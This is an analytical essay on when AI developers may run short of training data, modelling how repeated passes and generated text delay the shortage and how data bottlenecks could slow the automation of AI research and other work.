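The shortage of text may be less severe than this calculation suggests. The figure of 240 tokens per parameter comes from multiplying two findings from smaller runs, and Nesov said only that it might turn out to be the best ratio. A developer who is short of text can also depart from the best ratio. With one parameter in eight active, the 2026 run would need 280 trillion tokens, about as many as six passes over 46 trillion tokens would supply. Compute has also grown more slowly than Nesov expected. GPT-6 Astra used about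 a quarter of the 4 × 10^27 operations, so even at 240 tokens per parameter it would have needed about 200 trillion tokens.

The value of those repeated passes is uncertain too. One reader of the essay pointed out that the experiments on repetition used less than a trillion tokens. A collection of 40 trillion may already explain the Schrödinger equation in twenty different ways, so repeating it may add little. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws account for unoriginal text, because they measure how little each additional token helps. That addresses the concern for fresh text, but it doesn't show that five passes over a huge collection work as well as five over a small one. If repetition only doubled the value of the stock, instead of quadrupling it, the shortage would come about ten months sooner.

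### Holding real-world sources fixed

Generated text can now go into the estimate. Let S be the effective stock of real text, including the gain from repetition. Let m be the factor by which generation raises its value beyond that. Measuring the stock in real text means that generated text enters only through m, which prevents double counting. If D₀ is demand today, demand catches up with supply after t years, when

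m × S = D₀ × 10^(0.38t)

Solving for t gives

t = log₁₀(S/D₀)/0.38 + log₁₀(m)/0.38

The second term is the delay that generation provides. If m is 10, the delay is 1/0.38, or about 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues gave a 95% range of 0.27 to 0.48 for the growth rate, which puts the delay between 2.1 and 3.7 years. The language datasets on Epoch AI's list grew faster, at 3.7-fold a year, and at that rate the delay would be 1.8 years.

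The next table restarts the forecast at the end of 2026, with an effective stock of 400 trillion tokens. The three starting points are the size of Qwen3's dataset and the amounts of data that GPT-6 Astra would have needed at 20 and 240 tokens per parameter. The values of m include 1.8 and 5, the tops of the cautious and optimistic ranges from the rewriting experiments.

| Demand at the end of 2026 | m = 1 | m = 1.8 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
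|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 trillion tokens | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | 4.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 58 trillion tokens | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | 4.0 years | 4.8 years |
| 200 trillion tokens | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |

Under these assumptions, a shortage of general web text begins between late 2027 and 2032. Uncertainty about how much data the leading developers already use matters almost as much as uncertainty about m.

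A one-time gain delays the shortage only briefly because demand grows exponentially. A ten-year delay would need an m of about 6,300. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold around a quadrillion tokens of private text, and that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers could use much of it, because of privacy law and because rival companies own different parts of it.

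The result changes if m keeps growing. Suppose it rises by u orders of magnitude a year from a starting value of m₀. Then

t = log₁₀(m₀ × S/D₀)/(0.38 − u)

If u is 0.19, half the growth rate of demand, the shortage takes twice as long to arrive. If u is 0.38 or more and there is no shortage already, data never becomes the limit while that growth continues. If m stops growing before a shortage begins, only its final value affects the date. For example, an m that doubles every year for three years and then stays at 8 delays the shortage by 2.4 years, the same as if it had been 8 from the start.

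To keep up with demand for five years, m would have to grow about 80-fold. That seems unlikely for ordinary web text, since more rewrites of the same page soon add little. In a subject with a reliable checker and an endless supply of tasks, such as chess, there may be no practical limit on m. Better models could also make better use of the same source, which would raise m in ways that today's experiments can't measure. The published values come from particular generators at one time, so they give the level of m but not its growth rate.

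### A domain with little recorded data

The same formula works for a single domain, using that domain's own stock, demand and m. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of Nemotron 3 Super adapted for Welsh and British users. Its training data included 2.6 million tokens of Welsh legislation and 7.2 million tokens of proceedings from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. More Welsh text exists, but these two sources can stand in for a domain with few records.

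Suppose a model needs the equivalent of 1 billion tokens of fresh text, an invented figure, to know Welsh law and politics thoroughly. If four passes make the source's 9.8 million tokens equivalent to 39 million, the developer has about 4% of what the model needs. The formula gives t = −3.7 years, so if demand had been growing at the usual rate, the shortage began in early 2023. Generated text would have to multiply the source's effective size by 25 to close the gap today. An m of 5 would give the developer only about a fifth of the requirement. Even if the model needed only 100 million tokens, the source with repetition would still be too small.

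The two Welsh sources make up about 0.000002% of the indexed web, so the standard forecast would still put the global limit at 2028 without them. Doubling the amount of English text on the web would delay that limit by several months, but it would not give the developer any more Senedd records.

Demand is usually the least certain number in such an estimate. A model that has learned law from English statutes and Welsh from other documents may need much less than a billion tokens about Welsh law, and only an experiment can show how much less. The global growth rate may not apply either, since developers need more text about a domain only if they want models to know it better.

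Korean is a less extreme case. The developers of Solar Open found high-quality Korean text scarce compared with English and relied heavily on synthetic data, which reached 64% of the mixture in later stages of training. They also selected Korean and English text on finance, law and medicine by hand, but this came to only 0.4 trillion tokens, about 2% of the total. Stan reports that the Chinese government has responded to its own shortage with a plan to build national AI datasets by 2028.

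Generated data can help in a specialised domain that has a large written record. Nvidia's developers made legal training data from court decisions, contracts and regulations, including 5.4 million model-written case summaries. They added it to the training of a model with 3 billion active parameters, and its average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Some of the gain may come from practising the test's format, because several of the datasets consist of questions much like LegalBench's, and one is named after it. Also, most workplaces don't publish their reasoning at length as courts do.

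Will Depue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that the main limit is now how well the data covers particular domains. Depue thinks models do badly almost only where the web has little relevant text, and that they would be as good at accounting as they are at programming if they had as much data on it. The essay doesn't test this, and programming also has better tools for checking answers, which could explain some of the gap. But if coverage matters even half as much as Depue thinks, a forecast about a particular skill should start from the records of that skill, because the total amount of text on the web is of little use for predicting it.

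### Common errors

Some forecasts count repetition twice. The effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens already includes several passes over roughly 100 trillion, so multiplying it by four because "text can be used four times" wrongly adds 1.6 years to the forecast. The mistake is easy to make because the figure is often quoted without this explanation. Depue, for example, writes that there are "only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text", which matches Epoch AI's estimate but doesn't mention repetition. The same mistake is possible with scaling laws. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* explains that laws for repeated text replace the token count D with a quantity called effective data, so a forecaster who puts effective data into the formula should not adjust it for repetition again. The value of m must also come from a comparison with repeated text,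 because m already includes repetition if the baseline was a single pass.

Another error is to apply one m to every domain. Suppose a training mixture is 90% web text with an m of 1.8, 9% programming tasks with an m of 100, and 1% lift repair records with an m of 1. The average m is about 10.6, which suggests a delay of 2.7 years, but the actual delay is about eight months for the web text, more than five years for the programming tasks and zero for the repair records. Forecasts that make this error usually give a single multiplier without naming the subject or the test. Roberts and colleagues found large differences even within one set of rewritten web pages. As compute grew, the best share of rewritten text levelled off at 32% for predicting general text and 77% for answering questions, and reached 100% for maths and code, subjects in which the rewriter was already strong.

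Confusing a stock with a flow is harder to notice, because people quote both in tokens. The indexed web is a stock of 510 trillion tokens. Next year's model can learn from the same pages as this year's, so "exhaustion" means only that one training run uses all of them. The tokens people uploaded in 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated at 180 trillion to 500 trillion, are a flow. Much of that text is on platforms that search engines can't read, so the indexed web does not nearly double every year, as comparing the two figures might suggest. Useful flows can be small. When Nvidia updated its collection of code from GitHub to September 2025, it added 173 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on.

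Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people paid to type for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If all of that text were good enough for training, the first year's work would nearly double the filtered stock and delay the shortage by about nine months.

Forecasters who take m from an experiment often leave out the compute needed to generate the text. Under Roberts and colleagues' estimate of this compute, the total rises by a third if the rewriter is as large as the model being trained and half the training tokens are rewrites. That equals about two months of growth in compute at the current rate. Generation takes much more compute if a checker rejects most of the output. Keeping one attempt in 50 takes about 100 operations per parameter for each token kept, compared with 6 to train on it. If text kept at this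 rate made up half the training data, the total would rise more than ninefold, or about 1.4 years of growth. A forecast probably contains this error if it adds a large m and leaves its compute projection unchanged. These figures do not account for developers using the same generated text to train several models, which lowers the compute per model.

Running out of text need not stop progress, according to Villalobos and colleagues, though many readers assume it does. A developer with a fixed amount of text can still train larger models on it. Under the Chinchilla law, the penalty for finite model size makes up about 45% of the reducible loss (the part above E) at the compute-optimal point. An enormous model could remove almost all of that penalty without any more text. To get the same reduction by scaling up the model and the data together, a developer would need about 50 times as much compute.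 With revised constants, Villalobos and colleagues put the possible gain at up to 100-fold. Achieving that gain would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, enough for three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau.

That calculation holds everything else fixed, including the learning algorithm and the supply of generated text, and assumes that developers don't respond to the shortage by paying for more data. Epoch AI observed in 2024 that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Depue puts spending on outside data at about $7 billion a year and expects it to exceed $100 billion by 2030. The $7 billion is still a small fraction of what AI companies spend on compute, so data is not yet the main limit by Epoch AI's criterion.

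## Using the definition in forecasts of automated research and work

In the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson divides future AI progress into three overlapping stages and asks which data could run short in each. First, companies keep scaling up their models until AI systems match people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Finally, AI systems learn thousands of other jobs.

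Davidson thinks data shortages might significantly delay the first stage. He thinks they would also slow the second, but would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year after the second stage.

This table applies the working definition of non-synthesisable data to each stage:

| Stage | Data that models of that stage could not generate | Who could supply it |
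|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Records of how good researchers choose projects, and results of large training runs that nobody has done | AI companies, from their own work |
| Software intelligence explosion | Results of experiments with newly invented methods | AI companies, if they have enough compute |
| Spread through other work | Unrecorded skills, private records, customers' reactions, and results of physical experiments | Workers, employers, customers and laboratories |

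### Automating AI research

AI companies have better access to data at this stage than at the last one, because they are automating their own work. They can record their researchers' screens, turn past projects into reinforcement learning (RL) environments and see exactly where a model goes wrong. They also have plenty of code, but Davidson says they have much less data showing good research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Skills learned through RL still seem to transfer only to a limited extent, so companies may have to build separate data for most parts of the research process.

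Research taste is hard to practise because the results take so long to arrive. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The surest test of such an idea is a large training run, and a model can't generate the result of a run that hasn't happened, any more than it can for a drug trial. If a company tested a hypothetical 200 ideas a year at large scale, it would have 2,000 examples after ten years. The SWE-rebench pipeline automatically produced more than 20,000 programming tasks.

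Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, expects this kind of shortage to slow an intelligence explosion. In Transformer's account of the sceptics' case, AI research also involves coordinating dozens of research projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities and making the chips for them. Much of the knowledge needed for this work is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run, so an AI system that learned more efficiently would still lack it. Chipmaking matters least here, since a software intelligence explosion would run mostly on existing chips, but the other skills are harder to do without.

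Dwarkesh Patel, whose Dwarkesh Podcast covers AI, was also sceptical until recently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay for the podcast from earlier in 2026, Patel estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, up to nearly a million times as many. Patel concluded that models would need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

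Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel calculated that this could not close the gap. At the compute-optimal point, the penalty for limited model size is about 45% of the reducible loss. An infinitely large model would avoid that penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty 1.82 times as high. This would reduce the text it needs by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

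In November, Patel (2026) announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes solution, persuaded Patel that models that learn less efficiently than people can still do the research needed to fix that inefficiency. The earlier essay had left this question open.

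Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI company can use a training method that works even if nobody knows why. Testing thousands of unpromising ideas is therefore more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up the work. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This is weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose research directions. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can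 ask powerful questions in mathematics, and replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

Cindy Wu objected that a model can only improve on a measure that someone has defined, and that defining a good one takes data and environments. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that AI research already has good measures, such as the loss on text held back from training or the time a model takes to master an unfamiliar video game. Patel also says that pretraining datasets have improved mainly through better ways to filter data and make synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers developed these methods without being experts in other fields, so automated researchers could do the same.

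That answer relies on Patel and Han's pretraining experiment, which supports the point about filtering but did not cover synthetic data or data from experts. Patel's case is strongest for research problems where a computer can measure success quickly and cheaply, and weaker for deciding which expensive experiments to run.

This stage can end before AI masters every part of research. Davidson's milestone, AI-human parity, comes when a company would make about as much progress using only AI systems as using only human researchers with no AI developed after 2020. AI could reach parity by being fast and numerous while remaining poor at tasks with little data, and people would continue to do those tasks. According to a footnote in the version on Forethought's newsletter, if people and AI together supplied ten times as much research labour, and labour accounted for about half of progress, software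 would improve about three times as fast, since 10^0.5 is about 3.2.

One reader of the newsletter doubted that progress could keep accelerating at that point. Researchers have to keep updating their taste from a few recent results, and an AI system that needs thousands of examples may fall behind. If so, AI would need roughly human sample efficiency before an explosion could get far.

### A software intelligence explosion

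Davidson argues that an explosion would not need a growing amount of data. He describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and points out that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Data could not grow much anyway, because compute would stay roughly constant. Since training takes 6ND operations, training on ten times as many tokens with the same compute would require a model a tenth the size.

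This argument holds for training tokens but is weaker for real-world sources. Published rates of software progress mostly measure savings in compute, and some of those savings came from using more text, as with the Chinchilla rule. Patel and Han's experiment, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, gives another reason for caution. Its largest runs used only about 6 billion tokens. A developer who needs that many must accept most of the oldest collection, which held about 9 billion, but can be very selective with the newest collection, which is much larger.

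So part of the measured progress depended on having more real text to choose from, even though the models didn't train on more of it. Patel and Han describe this as using up "a finite stock", which developers can't filter indefinitely.

How much this matters for an explosion depends on the returns to software research, a parameter Epoch AI describes in its review. If the returns are 1, doubling the total research effort to date doubles the efficiency of AI software. Above 1, each round of improvement contributes more than the next one requires, so progress accelerates. Below 1, progress gradually dies out. Published estimates fall both above and below 1.

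Patel and Han measured an improvement of 1.57-fold a year from data and model recipes together, but only 1.24-fold from better recipes alone. If every gain from data stopped, progress would fall to about 48% of its previous rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. Davidson argues, in discussing compute, that halving the rate of progress would halve the estimated returns. By the same reasoning, losing all the data gains would reduce a returns estimate of 1.5 to about 0.7, too low for an explosion. If only a quarter of the data gains depended on new raw text, losing that quarter would reduce the estimate to 1.3, and progress would still accelerate.

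The smaller reduction seems more likely for web text, because most of the collections were selected from Common Crawl, and automated researchers could probably find better selections. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that much of this work involves trying different data and seeing how well the models perform. AI could make that testing faster.

Data from experts poses a greater problem for the premise. In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho's best guess is that software progress is tenfold a year. That estimate includes later stages of training, for which companies have been buying more and more demonstrations and environments. Experts can't make these a hundred times faster because AI research has sped up. A forecaster who assumes that tenfold progress will continue during an explosion also assumes that generated data can replace this human work.

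Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Mechanize essay on expert data, makes the assumption explicit in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He describes an explosion as a feedback loop with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance within three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher figure. His median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he had expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045.

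Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of an explosion within three years at over 50%. He expects AI's inefficient use of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI systems are doing the research. Erdil does not single out data as his reason for doubt, so the difference between their probabilities is not an estimate of how much data shortages matter.

#### The paradigm tax

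Even if AI has enough data when an explosion starts, the explosion could make that data obsolete, because people will have written nothing about the techniques that AI invents. Davidson's paradigm tax comes from this problem. AI might match people at today's research and then fall behind them again after changing how the research works.

Adding a paper on a new method to the next model's training data would help only a little, because current models learn slowly from a few documents. A company would instead have to generate a larger collection, which could include working code, failed attempts and actual experimental results. Companies could also improve models' sample efficiency or their ability to learn from information supplied during a task. They could avoid unfamiliar methods altogether, but then they might miss some of the best ones.

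Under the working definition, a procedure with enough compute to run experiments could replace most of this collection without people. A model that understands the method can easily generate the tutorials. But the company has to observe whether the method still works at a much larger scale.

As with the human-quality ceiling, Davidson argues that progress could still accelerate because the tax would be about the same for every new method. But the tax may change from one method to the next. The first new method would probably leave programming languages, hardware and most research techniques unchanged, so existing human writing would remain useful. After ten new methods, much less of it might be relevant, so the tax would rise for a while. If it rose fast enough, it could stop progress from accelerating. The tax would level off once little of the old literature mattered, or disappear if AI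 learned to master new methods from a few examples. Davidson expects AI to learn this eventually, and points out that it has an advantage over people because thousands of copies can read about a new method and practise it at the same time.

Reed is less optimistic. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weak at inventing new paradigms. If he is right, there might be few new methods for the tax to apply to, but progress would be slow because of that shortage rather than the tax.

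The second stage may matter less than the other two for forecasting dates. Doubling the length of a six-month explosion adds six months, but failing to automate research taste, or having to collect years of data from factories and hospitals, could add much more.

### Learning the rest of the economy

During an intelligence explosion, companies would train AI mainly for AI research, so it would lack knowledge of how a particular hospital admits patients or a factory repairs its machines. Davidson argues that it would learn quickly when given the chance. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either game. Engineers designed the Transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people use it to study physics.

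AI developers also have an advantage over evolution, which did not select hunters for skill at physics. Developers could design a learning method using coding and maths tasks, test it on unfamiliar games, accounting software and government computer systems, and improve it until it worked on all of them. Davidson thinks success across such different digital tasks would be strong evidence that the method would also work on physical ones.

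The examples show that an algorithm can work in a new domain, but not that it will need little data there. AlphaZero needed millions of new practice games to learn Go, and had a perfect simulator to play them in. The Transformer needed to train on large collections of images before it could recognise images well. Davidson's forecast requires that a method's sample efficiency also transfers to new domains. A method that learns new software from ten examples might still need a million attempts to learn to handle wet cloth.

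Robotics is a useful test because people adapt to new machines easily. The Dwarkesh Podcast's data black hole essay notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* predicts that robotics will nevertheless follow the path of language models. Robots would first learn by imitating large numbers of demonstrations and then practise in simulations based on real scenes. If Vedder is right, robots will still need a large collection of demonstrations.

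In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue objects that even unlimited data efficiency can't replace data that doesn't exist, such as records of tacit knowledge and undocumented processes. He argues that the speed of automation will depend directly on how fast companies can collect data about the economy. With that data, he thinks current methods could automate most valuable work without an intelligence explosion.

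Depue's objection is right for particular facts. A better learner could find out from one example which form a hospital uses, but without one it would have to guess. The objection is weaker for skills, because an AI system could sometimes develop its own way of doing a job instead of copying an employee's. It would still need access to the workplace to try things and see the results.

Depue also argues that the last missing data can be the most valuable. Suppose a job consists of 100 separate tasks a week and an AI system does each correctly 99% of the time. It completes only 37% of weeks without a mistake, so the employer still needs someone to check its work. Raising the rate to 99.99% makes an error-free week 99% likely. The data needed for this improvement may describe situations so rare that nobody thought to record them.

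### How long collection would take

Davidson imagines recording 1,000 people in each job for four months. If everyone cooperated, this would yield about 333 person-years of experience for each job. He expects highly specialised roles to take longer, because an AI system might have to learn from the only person who does the job.

Whether 333 person-years is enough depends on how efficiently the system learns:

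recording time = (years a person needs × data the AI needs relative to a person) / number of people recorded

Suppose developers record 1,000 people doing a job that takes a person three years to learn. If an AI system needs 100 times as much experience as a person, it needs 300 person-years of recordings, which take 3.6 months to collect, close to Davidson's figure of four months. Collection takes three years if the system needs 1,000 times as much experience, and thirty years if it needs 10,000 times as much. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's earlier experience of the world. Davidson's figure therefore depends on an explosion having already produced much more efficient learning methods. Recording more people would also shorten the time, if enough people do the job.

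The same 333 person-years of recordings can also miss rare events and long-term results. An event that each worker sees on average once every ten years should appear about 33 times, but one that each worker sees once every 1,000 years has only a 28% chance of appearing at all, although a large company might face it every year. No recording lasts longer than four months, so none can cover an accountant's whole financial year or show whether a lift repair lasted until the next winter.

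Reed expects the first round of recording to fail and thinks researchers would also need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years to an AI takeoff, according to Transformer.

The next table roughly shows how the delays add up, using invented figures in months. The quick case needs one round of recording, and the slow cases need three, one after another. The last column assumes that AI makes training and testing six times faster.

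| Step | Quick case | Slow case | Slow case, faster AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating access | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Recording people at work | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Training and testing | 0.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Waiting for real outcomes | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 7.5 | 45 | 37.5 |

The quick case fits Davidson's guess of a year, and the slow case fits Reed's several years. Doing the training and testing six times faster shortens the slow case by only a sixth, because people and physical events take up most of the time. More capable AI could save more time by making the first round succeed. Companies could also shorten the total by recording continuously while they train, or by negotiating with many employers at once.

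Some outcomes can't be hurried. A bank may have to wait years to find out whether a new lending policy reduces defaults, and a drug trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse. Transformer found that both sides mostly accept this kind of delay. The delay affects some jobs much more than others, so a forecast of when AI could do most office work shouldn't assume the same waiting time as one for when it could develop new medicines.

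### Access to private records

Companies' files already contain much of the data that AI would need, but the companies may refuse to share it. Their records help them compete, and an AI company could use those records to build a product and sell it to their rivals. Davidson says the most successful sales pitch for business AI today is a promise never to train on the customer's data.

He gives two reasons to expect this to change. Data from one company could be useful across the whole economy, so an AI company could pay more for it than the owner could earn by keeping it secret. Or the owner could have a private version of the model trained on its records and keep both to itself. Once one company in a competitive industry had done this, its rivals would find it hard not to do the same.

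The first kind of deal can fail even when it would make everyone richer. A footnote in the Forethought newsletter version gives the example of a sandwich industry with three companies, which supply bread, butter and cheese and make $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 because it has the only scarce input left. The two sellers then share $1, down from $2, so no pair wants to sell first.

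A sale by all three is also unstable, because however they divide the $9, at least one company gets $3 or less and could get $4 by holding out. They would all do better by agreeing to sell and split the gains, but such agreements are hard to make. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

Private versions avoid that problem but leave each model with less data. If the 1,000 recorded workers are spread evenly over 50 companies that won't share their recordings, each company has 20 workers and gets only 6.7 person-years of data from four months of recording. That is plenty for an AI that learns a three-year job as efficiently as a person does, but far too little for one that needs 100 times as much experience. Access to other companies' recordings therefore matters much less if AI learns efficiently.

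A reader of *A Stargate for Data* argued that large companies should refuse to share their data because it will become more valuable as it becomes scarcer. According to this reader, many of the publishers who sold training rights to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it. The reader would prefer a model that keeps learning after the company installs it but passes nothing back to its developer, similar to Davidson's private versions.

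Law, distrust and resistance from employees could also cause delays. Davidson doubts that privacy law would be a strong barrier, since companies already store sensitive data with outside cloud providers and could train models on their own systems. But he accepts that it could cause significant delays in heavily regulated industries. Forecasters should therefore expect hospitals to share their records later than online shops do, even if AI could learn both kinds of work equally fast.

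### Evidence that would narrow the disagreements

The forecasts differ most in how much data they expect future AI to need. A good test would give people and AI systems something that appeared after the AI's training ended, such as a new programming language or an unusual video game, and count the hours of real practice each needed to reach the same standard, excluding practice the AI generated for itself. If the AI needed 1,000 times as much practice as people one year and 100 times as much the next, the recording time in the earlier example would fall from three years to under four months. That would strongly support Davidson and Kokotajlo. If models became much better at mathematics and programming but still needed almost as much practice relative to people, Reed and Depue would have the better case.

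Erdil made a related prediction in the debate that Patel hosted. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Beating them would be evidence of efficient learning only if the AI had little practice at each one.

A digital test would not settle whether the efficiency carries over to physical work. To test that, researchers could take a learning method developed entirely on digital tasks and use it, unchanged, to train robots. If the method reduced the practice needed to learn unfamiliar software by a factor of 100, and the real demonstrations needed to teach a robot to fold laundry by a similar factor, Davidson's argument about transfer would be much stronger. If the second reduction were only a factor of two or three, it would suggest that physical jobs need their own large datasets. Erdil also expects robots to fold laundry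 at roughly human speed in 2027, but the hours of real demonstrations they needed would be more informative than their speed.

Contracts would be the best evidence about access. Forecasters could pick a competitive industry such as insurance or freight and track how many companies let anyone train AI on their internal records, and whether they insist on private versions of that AI. If most rivals followed within a year of the first such deal, Davidson's forecast for competitive industries would look reasonable. If the first deals led other companies to raise their prices or refuse to sell, AI could remain short of data about that industry long after it could learn the work.
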